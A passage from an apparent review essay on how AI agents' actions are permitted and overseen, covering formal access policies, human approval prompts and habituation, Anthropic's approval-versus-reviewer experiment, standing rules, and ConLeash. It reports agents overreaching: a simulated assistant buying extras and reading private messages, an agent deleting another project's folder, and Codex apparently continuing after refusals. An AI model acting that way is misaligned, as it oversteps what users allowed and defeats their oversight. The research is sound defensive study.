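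Mostofa and colleagues tried this on 228 public projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, a language that bases access on relationships such as ownership. The policies in these projects are access rules for applications, so none of them were written for an agent's task.

| Language | Valid after repair | Decisions matching the tests | Sampled tests judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
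| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

The first two columns of figures show the limits of relying on a validator. Nearly every policy was well formed, but in Cedar and Rego roughly one decision in five or six disagreed with the tests. Validation is still worth doing, because 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed it.

When a test and the policy disagree, a developer has one request to look at, along with the evidence behind the expected decision. Sometimes the test is wrong. In one test of a bookstore application, the expected decision was to refuse a user access to a certain book, but the policy allowed it. The system rechecked the evidence, found a code comment granting that access, and corrected the test.

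Agreement between a policy and its tests is harder to interpret. On average, the tests exercised between 56.3% and 70.2% of a Cedar policy's rules, so a mistake in the rest could go unnoticed. The policy and the tests also come from the same evidence, so both can miss the same detail. In a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let one named user view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The user's name wasn't in the evidence, so the model wrote a rule giving access to every logged-in user, and all the tests passed. Mostofa and colleagues consider the broader rule an improvement that reaches the intended audience, and the album's name suggests they may be right. But only the owner of the photos can say whether it is acceptable to let every logged-in user see them.

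### Does the translation need its own check?

A solver can prove that a policy P allows no call outside a requirement S. This helps Ana only if S stays within A, the set of calls she would accept. A solver can't check that because A isn't written down. If a model translates her request into S, the proof will be about the model's interpretation of her request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a request and its formal policy should agree on every decision, so the translation between them needs its own checking procedure. It criticizes existing systems because they usually have a model translate the request, then strictly enforce the output without validating it. But any automatic check would have to interpret the same ambiguous request, so it would sometimes be wrong too. The paper leaves open whether restricted policy languages, or fixed structures for the text, could make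 such a check reliable enough.

Ana's invoice gives a way to try it. Suppose her software offers this template:

> The agent may pay [vendor] up to $[amount], [once / any number of times].

Ordinary code turns the completed sentence into a policy. To check that code, a specialist can separately write down what the sentence should mean and have a solver search for any vendor, amount or earlier payment for which the code gives a different result. If there is none, the translation is correct however the template is filled in, so nobody has to check it again for each task. The specialist's reading could still differ from Ana's, for example on whether "up to $500" applies to each payment or to the total. It would be worth testing the wording on ordinary users because the template is reused, whereas there is no time to do this for a policy that exists for only five minutes.

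So a template supplies a correctness check for the step from the completed sentence to the policy, but not for the earlier step from "Pay my Acme invoice" to the completed sentence. Software can confirm that the vendor exists in Ana's accounts, but if two vendors have similar names, it can't determine which one she means. A model filling in the template would also have to guess the amount, though Ana can see that guess because it is one of three values in a sentence she can read.

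Like Habib and colleagues' form, the template can't express everything. For instance, it has no place for "the amount on the invoice". AutoCedar had a similar limitation when it was tested on requests taken from documents in healthcare, education and conference management. The vocabulary it built for each application could express only 85.4% of the requests, though its policies decided 99.3% of those correctly. If a request doesn't fit, the software has to report this to the user. A model that must always return a completed template may drop the part of Ana's request that doesn't fit, and the policy will then differ from what she meant even if the rest is translated correctly.

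For routine tasks, I still expect templates to work better than having a model write Cedar or Python directly. If Ana hasn't mentioned an amount, the software can leave it blank and prompt her to fill it in.

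## What happens when people must approve actions one at a time?

A template with a blank for the amount needs Ana's attention once, before the agent starts. Many agents instead interrupt the task with a permission prompt whenever they propose an action that no rule allows. Each prompt is easy enough to judge on its own. If the fiftieth prompt proposed a payment to a stranger, Ana would probably refuse it if she read it as carefully as the first.

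People who must approve actions one at a time are unlikely to check each one carefully, because of two well-studied limits of human attention. They stop looking at dialogs they have seen many times, and they miss dangers that hardly ever occur. A design that reduces one of these problems may do little about the other. Most of the experiments are older than today's agents and used phone warnings, pop-ups, emails or medical images. The experiments concern single decisions, so they apply much more directly to permission prompts than to whole policies.

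### Dialogs people have seen before

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* as a comparison the brain makes automatically. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a later warning looks similar, they rely on the model and pay less attention to what is on the screen.

To see how this affects behavior, Vance and colleagues built an app store and had students install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks, on their own phones. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions named four permissions that no app should have, such as deleting the user's photos or charging a credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on them before starting. They could also lose their course credit if they reviewed too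 many apps with these permissions.

The analysis covers 102 students, who saw 7,248 warnings in total, fewer than five per student each weekday. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance, sometimes with an animation, still rejected 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by only about 3%, but this added up because students saw about 70 warnings on average.

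Some of the decline may have occurred because students who installed a risky app found that nothing bad happened and concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But nothing bad happened in either group, so this can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. Risky permissions weren't rare enough to explain the decline, since 37% of the warnings listed one.

Students were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings. In a companion experiment, brain scans and eye tracking also showed that attention fell and then only partly recovered between workdays.

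Attention can fall much faster when prompts come in quick succession, as an agent's often do. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways of drawing people's eyes to the important part of a dialog. In one experiment, people had to answer the same pop-up repeatedly until the researchers changed its text. Only 14% noticed immediately, according to a review by Vance and colleagues. The follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), varied the number of repetitions. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds.

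More people noticed the change when the dialog made them wait before they could dismiss it. Repetition still wore down their attention with some designs, but not with the two that forced them to interact with the changed text itself. For a payment, the equivalent might be to make Ana type the amount before she can approve it, which would be tiresome by the tenth payment of the day.

These pop-up tasks were artificial, and the results may be less reliable than they seem. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication that added a monetary incentive and failed to reproduce the original data. It's hard to tell why, because the replication also made smaller changes and used a different statistical test. The three-week phone experiment seems to be better evidence, partly because people saw a realistic number of warnings on their own devices.

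### Dangers that hardly ever occur

Suppose Ana answers 50 prompts every afternoon and one prompt in a thousand is an attack. She will see an attack about once every 20 afternoons. On the other 19, she could approve everything without reading it and get the same result in much less time. She would not learn from experience that this is a mistake until an attack came.

Even people who keep looking miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, searchers decide sooner that nothing is there, inspect fewer objects and become less willing to report a target.

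Even trained experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer. The hospital's experts had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than the six radiologists did.

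Approving a tool call is more like checking email than searching an X-ray, since a prompt usually contains only a line or two. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (3, 15 or 60 emails). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, though three attacks per person are too few to show much about any individual.

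Many other email experiments avoid this problem by using far more attacks than anyone would normally receive. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognize phishing, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails and acknowledges that this is unrealistic. Its participants also knew what the study was about and had as much time as they wanted. People would probably detect a smaller share of attacks in an agent's prompts than in such studies.

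As automation stops more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people get worse at catching them, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". So a better model or a tighter policy could make Ana a worse reviewer, although she would probably still be safer overall.

The effect of automation depends on which prompts it removes. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten attacks. If a filter blocks nine of the attacks, Ana sees 991 prompts, of which one (0.1%) is an attack. If software instead approves 900 safe actions without asking her, she sees 100 prompts, and 10% of them are attacks. Progent is meant to do the second by asking only when a policy would grow. Showing her fewer prompts should also reduce habituation. But attacks may still be too rare at 10% for her to detect reliably. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained searchers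 can miss 40% or more of the targets at that rate.

The same article describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned afterwards whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried spreading the test cases throughout the task. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For 50 of the students, the researchers scattered 50 test displays among these. Every test display contained a T, which the researchers pointed out afterwards. The other 52 students got their test displays in one block, and only half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the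 real Ts than they did without the test displays, with no clear increase in false alarms. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

An agent product could likewise show Ana an occasional fake attack. However, when people searched for two different letters in Becker and colleagues' study, the tests mainly helped them find the letter that appeared in the tests more often. An attacker might make a malicious tool call look unlike the fakes. A simple delay helped people notice changed text in the pop-up experiments, but Becker and colleagues report that it doesn't eliminate the effect of rarity.

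### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The most direct evidence on approval prompts from an AI agent comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares human approval with automated review by one of the company's models.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

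The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that 800 were blocked only by the reviewer and 6 only by a tester, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the reviewer blocked by itself. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few to measure this difference well, but there is no sign that the testers were making up for the reviewer's weaknesses.

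The figure of 943 depends on the assumption that testers would have behaved the same way with the reviewer in place. They might have been less careful if they had known something else was checking. They might also have paid more attention if the reviewer had shown them only the doubtful prompts, an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation and rarity would both produce this pattern, since the later group had answered at least 50 prompts before seeing a dangerous command. Some of the drop may have another cause, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two percentages therefore come from different people, and those who click fastest may also get through the most prompts.

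Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, though, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they had become used to clicking through dialogs over the years, or they didn't understand the commands. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. If so, people working on their own files might do considerably better. Ana may also notice a strange payee more easily than a tester recognizes a dangerous shell command. On the other hand, people probably try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

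An independent repetition would be useful because Anthropic sells the product that contains the reviewer, and it published the result while announcing that the reviewer would become the default for most of its individual and team customers. The experiment also didn't measure how often the reviewer blocks safe actions, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The rate of wrongly blocked safe actions comes from an earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026. The company ran the reviewer on three sets of actions:

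| Actions | Number | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the employee wanted | 52 | Wrongly allowed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed 5.7% |

The 0.4% is about 40 calls in 10,000. Each wrongful block does fairly little harm, because the agent receives the reason for it and can usually find another way. But the rate was measured on an earlier version of the reviewer, and changes that improve detection can also increase wrongful blocks, so the version that caught 89% of the dangerous commands may have had a different error rate on safe ones. Anthropic gives no comparable rate for the testers, who may also have refused some harmless commands.

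In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the March version let a dangerous action through, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Under the definition of checking, this was a mistake about A, the set of actions the user would accept. The user could have corrected it quickly, provided she was reading the prompts.

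The post calls automated review "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment if people can review a few important actions more carefully than a long series of routine ones. That seems plausible, but the testers' 17% early in their sessions is not very encouraging.

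### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure in the March post was 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve prompts reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If a user wants 97% of the proposed actions, they will approve 97% of them even when paying perfect attention. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a user who rejects 30 in a thousand is mostly rejecting harmless actions, perhaps because the agent chose a clumsy method, and may still approve the dangerous one. A user who catches every attack can therefore have almost the same approval rate as one who catches none, so researchers have to insert known dangers to tell them apart.

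Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read at least some of them. They may do so because a plan comes at a natural pause, describes the whole approach, and affects whether they get what they asked for. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many unsafe plans people catch, because people also reject plans that lack a feature or take an approach they dislike, and sometimes reject a plan to ask for a revision. A plan can also be exactly what Ana wants and still rely on a policy that lets the agent pay anyone.

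The rejection rates of 39% for plans and 3% for prompts suggest that people engage more with a description of the task than with its individual steps, though not that they check plans 13 times as carefully. This gives some reason to test whether people would also read a short policy when they review the plan. Rejection rates for plans can't show whether they would, because a policy also covers actions that aren't in the plan.

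People's efforts to avoid prompts are perhaps stronger evidence that the prompts wear them out. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Without automated review, these users may hardly review actions at all.

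### When the prompt doesn't contain the answer

Even an attentive person can't make a good decision if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blog posts and a vulnerability database. There were 158 reports of confirmed harm, 49 that demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 that described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

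Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. Some reports involved both problems.

One of their examples is a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt contained a long line of shell code that checked for the file, changed it and searched it again. The prompt also offered to stop asking about future commands of the same type. A programmer could work out what this command did, but many other people could not. The command `python3 setup.py` is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. The prompt doesn't include that code, so a person can read the exact command and still not know what it will do. The explanatory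 text in a dialog can also be misleading.

We can't estimate from the 290 reports how often review fails, because people are more likely to post about a destroyed folder than about one that a prompt helped them save, and nobody knows how many agent sessions went without incident. Review also wasn't the only cause, since the model's own mistakes contributed to 168 of the reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218. But the reports do show that in some cases paying more attention wouldn't have been enough. A payment prompt that gives the recipient and the amount should be easier to judge than a shell command, as long as those are the details that matter.

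Zhong and colleagues propose letting users review the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, holds back the agent's file changes until the user has seen which files would change and accepts the result. It still requires permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. Ana could review edits to her invoices this way, but she would need to approve a payment before it left her account. She might also skim a long list of changes at the end of a session, though she would see it only once.

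#### How programmers describe their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The participants use agents in their own work, so the study avoids the artificial setting of Anthropic's experiment, but it relies on their own reports of what they do.

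| Answer about permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The categories overlap, since the same person may read one prompt and skim another. In the survey, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected requests. It is sensible to focus on these requests, but this works only if people can see the danger. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, may be expected and may not show whether the script deletes anything.

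The interviews help explain the decline. One participant was quite concerned about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request. A third said that three hours before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test the result. Changing the look of a dialog is unlikely to help with deadline pressure, which is a different problem from habituation.

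Nearly half of the respondents believe they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers blocked the dangerous command. These were different groups in different settings, so the gap doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about themselves. Still, Salerno and colleagues think the share who admit to becoming less careful is probably too low, and they note that people in Yan's 113-person experiment explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Salerno's respondents were also volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and may have had unusually strong views about permissions.

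Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals. If Ana approves 30 payments to new vendors while rushing to finish work, a system might infer that she wants it to approve such payments automatically. Approvals she gave because she was tired and in a hurry would then become a lasting permission. They recommend that designers not treat repeated approval, by itself, as a stable preference.

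Refusals are also ambiguous, because clicking "deny" blocks one tool call when the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have switched to an acceptable method, but the interviewee couldn't tell. Similarly, if Ana refuses to let the agent open her password file, she presumably doesn't want it to get the password some other way, but she can't say so in a dialog about one file.

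## Do people stay in better control when they set rules in advance?

A standing rule lets Ana rule out a whole approach, which she can't do in a dialog about one file, because the rule covers a class of later actions. She can also set it at a quiet moment instead of three hours before a deadline. One careful decision about a rule should protect her better than fifty hurried decisions about actions, but only if the rule settles those later decisions and she understands it correctly.

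### An assistant that did more than its user asked

The most direct test is the August 2026 experiment in which Yan used fixed labels instead of the unreliable mapper. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day that involved no attacker. The assistant tidied the user's inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The day's stated goals required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. Among other things, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's private messages and post publicly that the user was traveling.

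One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

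| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

In Yan's adjusted analysis, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions per person went through. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions ran in every group.

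"Automated review" was weaker here than in Claude Code, because the model could only allow an action or pass it to the user. The people in that group saw every overreach action and approved 46.1% of them. If the model had blocked the ten actions it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

The rules reduced prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action, but they didn't reliably save time. Setting them took about 31 seconds, which offset much of the time saved. Yan expects the benefit to grow over a longer period, since people set their rules only once.

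### Why the rules stopped so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. It probably looked like the cautious middle option, but it settles nothing in advance. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
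| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

So participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

People had good reasons to avoid a firm rule. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride, and the "never" rules did block 11 required actions. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything required. Even there, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", though they didn't know which actions would come up.

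Before the task, everyone had also said what the assistant should do in two example cases per category. In the group that set rules, people answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both in 22 instances. They set the matching rule in only 11 of these. Even people who seemed to have made up their minds were often unwilling to commit to a rule for cases they hadn't seen.

This isn't the whole explanation. "Ask" leads to the same dialog as approving each action by hand, so the rules should have done about as well. But people with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who approved every action by hand. Their approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions, including reading private messages, where it was 73.9% compared with 35.3%.

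Some of this is a selection effect. People who firmly objected to an action could choose "never", so they didn't see a prompt for it, and those who did see one were probably more willing to approve. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Even out of all 245 overreach actions, including those the rules had already blocked or allowed, the 133 approvals are 54%, well above 40.3%.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this either. People with rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that approved everything, although the two groups answered different mixes of prompts. Perhaps having set rules made people feel that they had already done the checking, or that anything reaching them had passed some kind of test, but Yan's data can't show whether either is true.

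Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. An action counts as "overreach" in this experiment if the task didn't call for it, even if the person wanted it. However, Yan could match 56 of the prompts to an example where the same person had answered "never" before the task, and participants approved 24 of those prompts.

Participants reported feeling in control with all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules and the other two designs. A company that surveyed its users about a feature like this would probably get encouraging answers whether or not the feature protected them.

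The experiment has several weaknesses. It had a single author, the groups were small, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random but later recruited only for the group with rules, so 19 of its 35 members joined that way. Among the original 94 people, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had rules. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the results are about these four broad categories, not standing rules in general.

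These participants also wrote their own rules rather than auditing generated ones. With a generated policy, the generator would already have chosen a rule such as "pay Acme, up to $500", and Ana would only accept or reject it, so she wouldn't have to commit herself in the same way. This might overcome people's preference for "ask". It might also make little difference, if she accepts proposed rules as readily as these participants accepted proposed actions.

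### Rules that are broader than they look

A person who writes a firm rule may not realize how much it allows. Claude Code users, for example, can write the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any shell command that starts with `python` without asking. The rule covers only one program, but that program runs whatever code the agent gives it. The agent can use `python -c` followed by a line of code to delete a folder, upload a file or start almost any other program on the computer.

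Anthropic considers interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. In its June 2026 figures, 43% of active users had interpreter rules and 5% allowed everything. Together, these groups made up nearly all the users who had written any rule for shell commands. The share of users who had written such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

We don't know how many of these users misunderstood their rules. Programmers generally know what Python can do, and some surely just wanted the prompts to stop. But the figures show that a rule can look narrow and restrict very little, even when the person relying on it wrote it. A user reading `Bash(python:*)` faces much the same problem as Alice with her recipient pattern, because the danger comes from what the program does with the text that follows.

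Anthropic's automated review now suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The settings file stays the same, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. This is safer, but it means the user can't tell from the file alone which commands will run without a prompt.

### Smaller rules, offered at the right moment

Yan's participants had to choose rules for cases they could only imagine. A system can instead wait until the agent proposes an action, then let the user turn her decision into a rule with clear limits. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) do this in *Options, Not Clicks* with ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tools.

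ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where it gets its data, where the result goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or writing. When a call needs approval, the dialog offers narrower and broader permissions, which for a file might cover that file, its folder, or the folder above. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within an approved permission on all four properties. If Ana lets the agent search her invoice folder, it can search there again without asking. It must ask again before searching her whole home folder, because that is a broader source of data, or before emailing an invoice to a stranger, because that sends the result somewhere she hasn't approved.

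She can also state a prohibition in her own words, such as "never send files outside this folder to anyone external". A model translates it into a formal rule, which overrides every permission.

Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with an ordinary dialog that offers "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Each of the 16 participants did three tasks with one and three with the other. They chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version in the ordinary dialog. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a prompt because earlier permissions covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

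This looks much better than the standing rules in Yan's experiment, where fewer than one rule in five settled anything. People seem more willing to commit to a narrow rule about the case in front of them than to a broad one about unknown cases. But the comparison is loose, because Li's participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and more than half used AI agents daily. The percentages also measure how often people granted lasting permissions, not how often they blocked something harmful. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" only to get rid of prompts, and someone with that habit may well pick the broadest option ConLeash offers.

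The limits did help when Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the developer had previously authorized. In one session, an agent working in one project later deleted a folder in another. An unlimited "always allow" would have caught none of the 291, while ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's automated review caught six, but it checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the user has already agreed to something like it.

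ConLeash had an advantage in this test because its designers also defined what counted as going too far. The developers probably wanted many of the 291 calls, and asking about all of them would have added nearly six prompts per session. Someone who has stopped reading prompts could approve the deletion in the other project as easily as everything else.

ConLeash also relies on a language model to assign the four properties to each call. The comparison with earlier permissions is then deterministic, but a wrong label can cause a missed prompt or an unnecessary one. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to translate. It also can't enforce some clear prohibitions because its rule language lacks the necessary concepts. In a separate benchmark, it couldn't enforce a ban on adding outsiders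 to calendar events because it couldn't distinguish internal from external addresses. It also can't express "allow this for today".

### Predicting the next decision

Some researchers want to apply people's past decisions to new cases without a written rule. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant should share particular items of personal data in tasks such as booking a flight. Participants could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. The researchers then used a model to predict each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

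The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when only its high-confidence answers were counted. Without any earlier answers from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time, but seeing their answers to just one to four requests helped considerably. A model like this could answer most of Ana's data prompts as she would have.

But the answer a user would have given may not match what the task needs. Of the participants, 97.0% shared at least one item that the task didn't require. When people mistakenly believed an item was needed, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from such choices will tend to learn the mistakes too, and if it predicted the choices perfectly, it would repeat every mistake.

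People were also least consistent in the areas where Ana has most to lose. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants were willing to allow everything or refuse everything, compared with only 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show how well a model could predict decisions about payments or deletions. With predictions, Ana also has nothing to inspect beforehand, whereas a knowledgeable friend could warn her about a written rule, even one like `Bash(python:*)`.

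### When the next case is different

Any rule based on one decision includes some facts about the case and leaves out others. It goes wrong when it leaves out the reason for the decision. Suppose Ana approves a $180 payment to Acme because she has an invoice for that amount. A rule that allows payments to Acme leaves out the invoice, so it will also allow a payment she doesn't owe.

Sometimes a finer rule solves this. Wu and colleagues found that for travel tasks, people chose to "always share" data 43.9% of the time with a calendar but only 17.8% with a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for "travel" would be wrong for at least one of these tools, so separate rules would do better.

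In other cases, no rule about tools or recipients captures the reason for the user's decision. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user can tell. If she approves one such request, a rule that lets the agent send the details to anyone who asks would be a mistake, and a rule limited to that one address won't help when another relative asks.

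Brigham and colleagues used a test system called Janus to compare six ways of involving users in permission decisions across three scenarios. They found that users' input can make an agent considerably safer, that help from a model can reduce the effort, and that no design was best in every situation. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's account of the results, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. The "users" were three simulated responders, so the comparison shows only how the designs perform if people behave in certain ways.

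A rule's failure on a later case matters less if the user can easily correct the rule. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems update their policies from the user's decisions but don't let her prevent or reverse the updates. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat a one-time decision as if it applied in all future circumstances.

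Revoking a rule may not be enough either. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which users can grant access to part of an application, such as one month of a calendar. If two permissions overlap, removing one may not end the access, because the other still covers it. Users have to keep track of the overlaps themselves. If Ana had one rule for paying Acme and another for paying all her suppliers, she could delete the Acme rule and the agent could still pay Acme.

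Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Yan's experiment shows why. A rule that allows spending covers both the ride to the airport and the lounge pass, though the user asked only for the ride. A contextual policy is meant to make this distinction, because the generator writes it from the request. Standing rules, particularly the "never" rules, might work better as outer limits on contextual policies, because Ana would notice if a "never" rule was too strict.

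For lasting permissions, Yan suggests the system could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm the rule before it took effect. This avoids treating every approval as a lasting preference, which Salerno and colleagues warn against, but a user who approved the messages without reading them might also confirm the rule without reading it.

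## What do current products let users see and change?

Ana can only confirm or correct a rule if the product shows it to her. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems from 2024 to 2026 and then tried out five agents that people already use. They asked how a user states a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that, and how it enforces those rules. Three of the proposals show how much the answers differ:

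| System | How the user states a policy | Where the internal rules come from | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Only through the request itself | A model predicts them from the request and context | Ordinary code |
| FORGE | In plain language | A model translates the user's words | Ordinary code |
| IsolateGPT | By choosing an option such as "always", "once" or "never" | The user's choice is the rule | The user's answers, which code applies to later requests |

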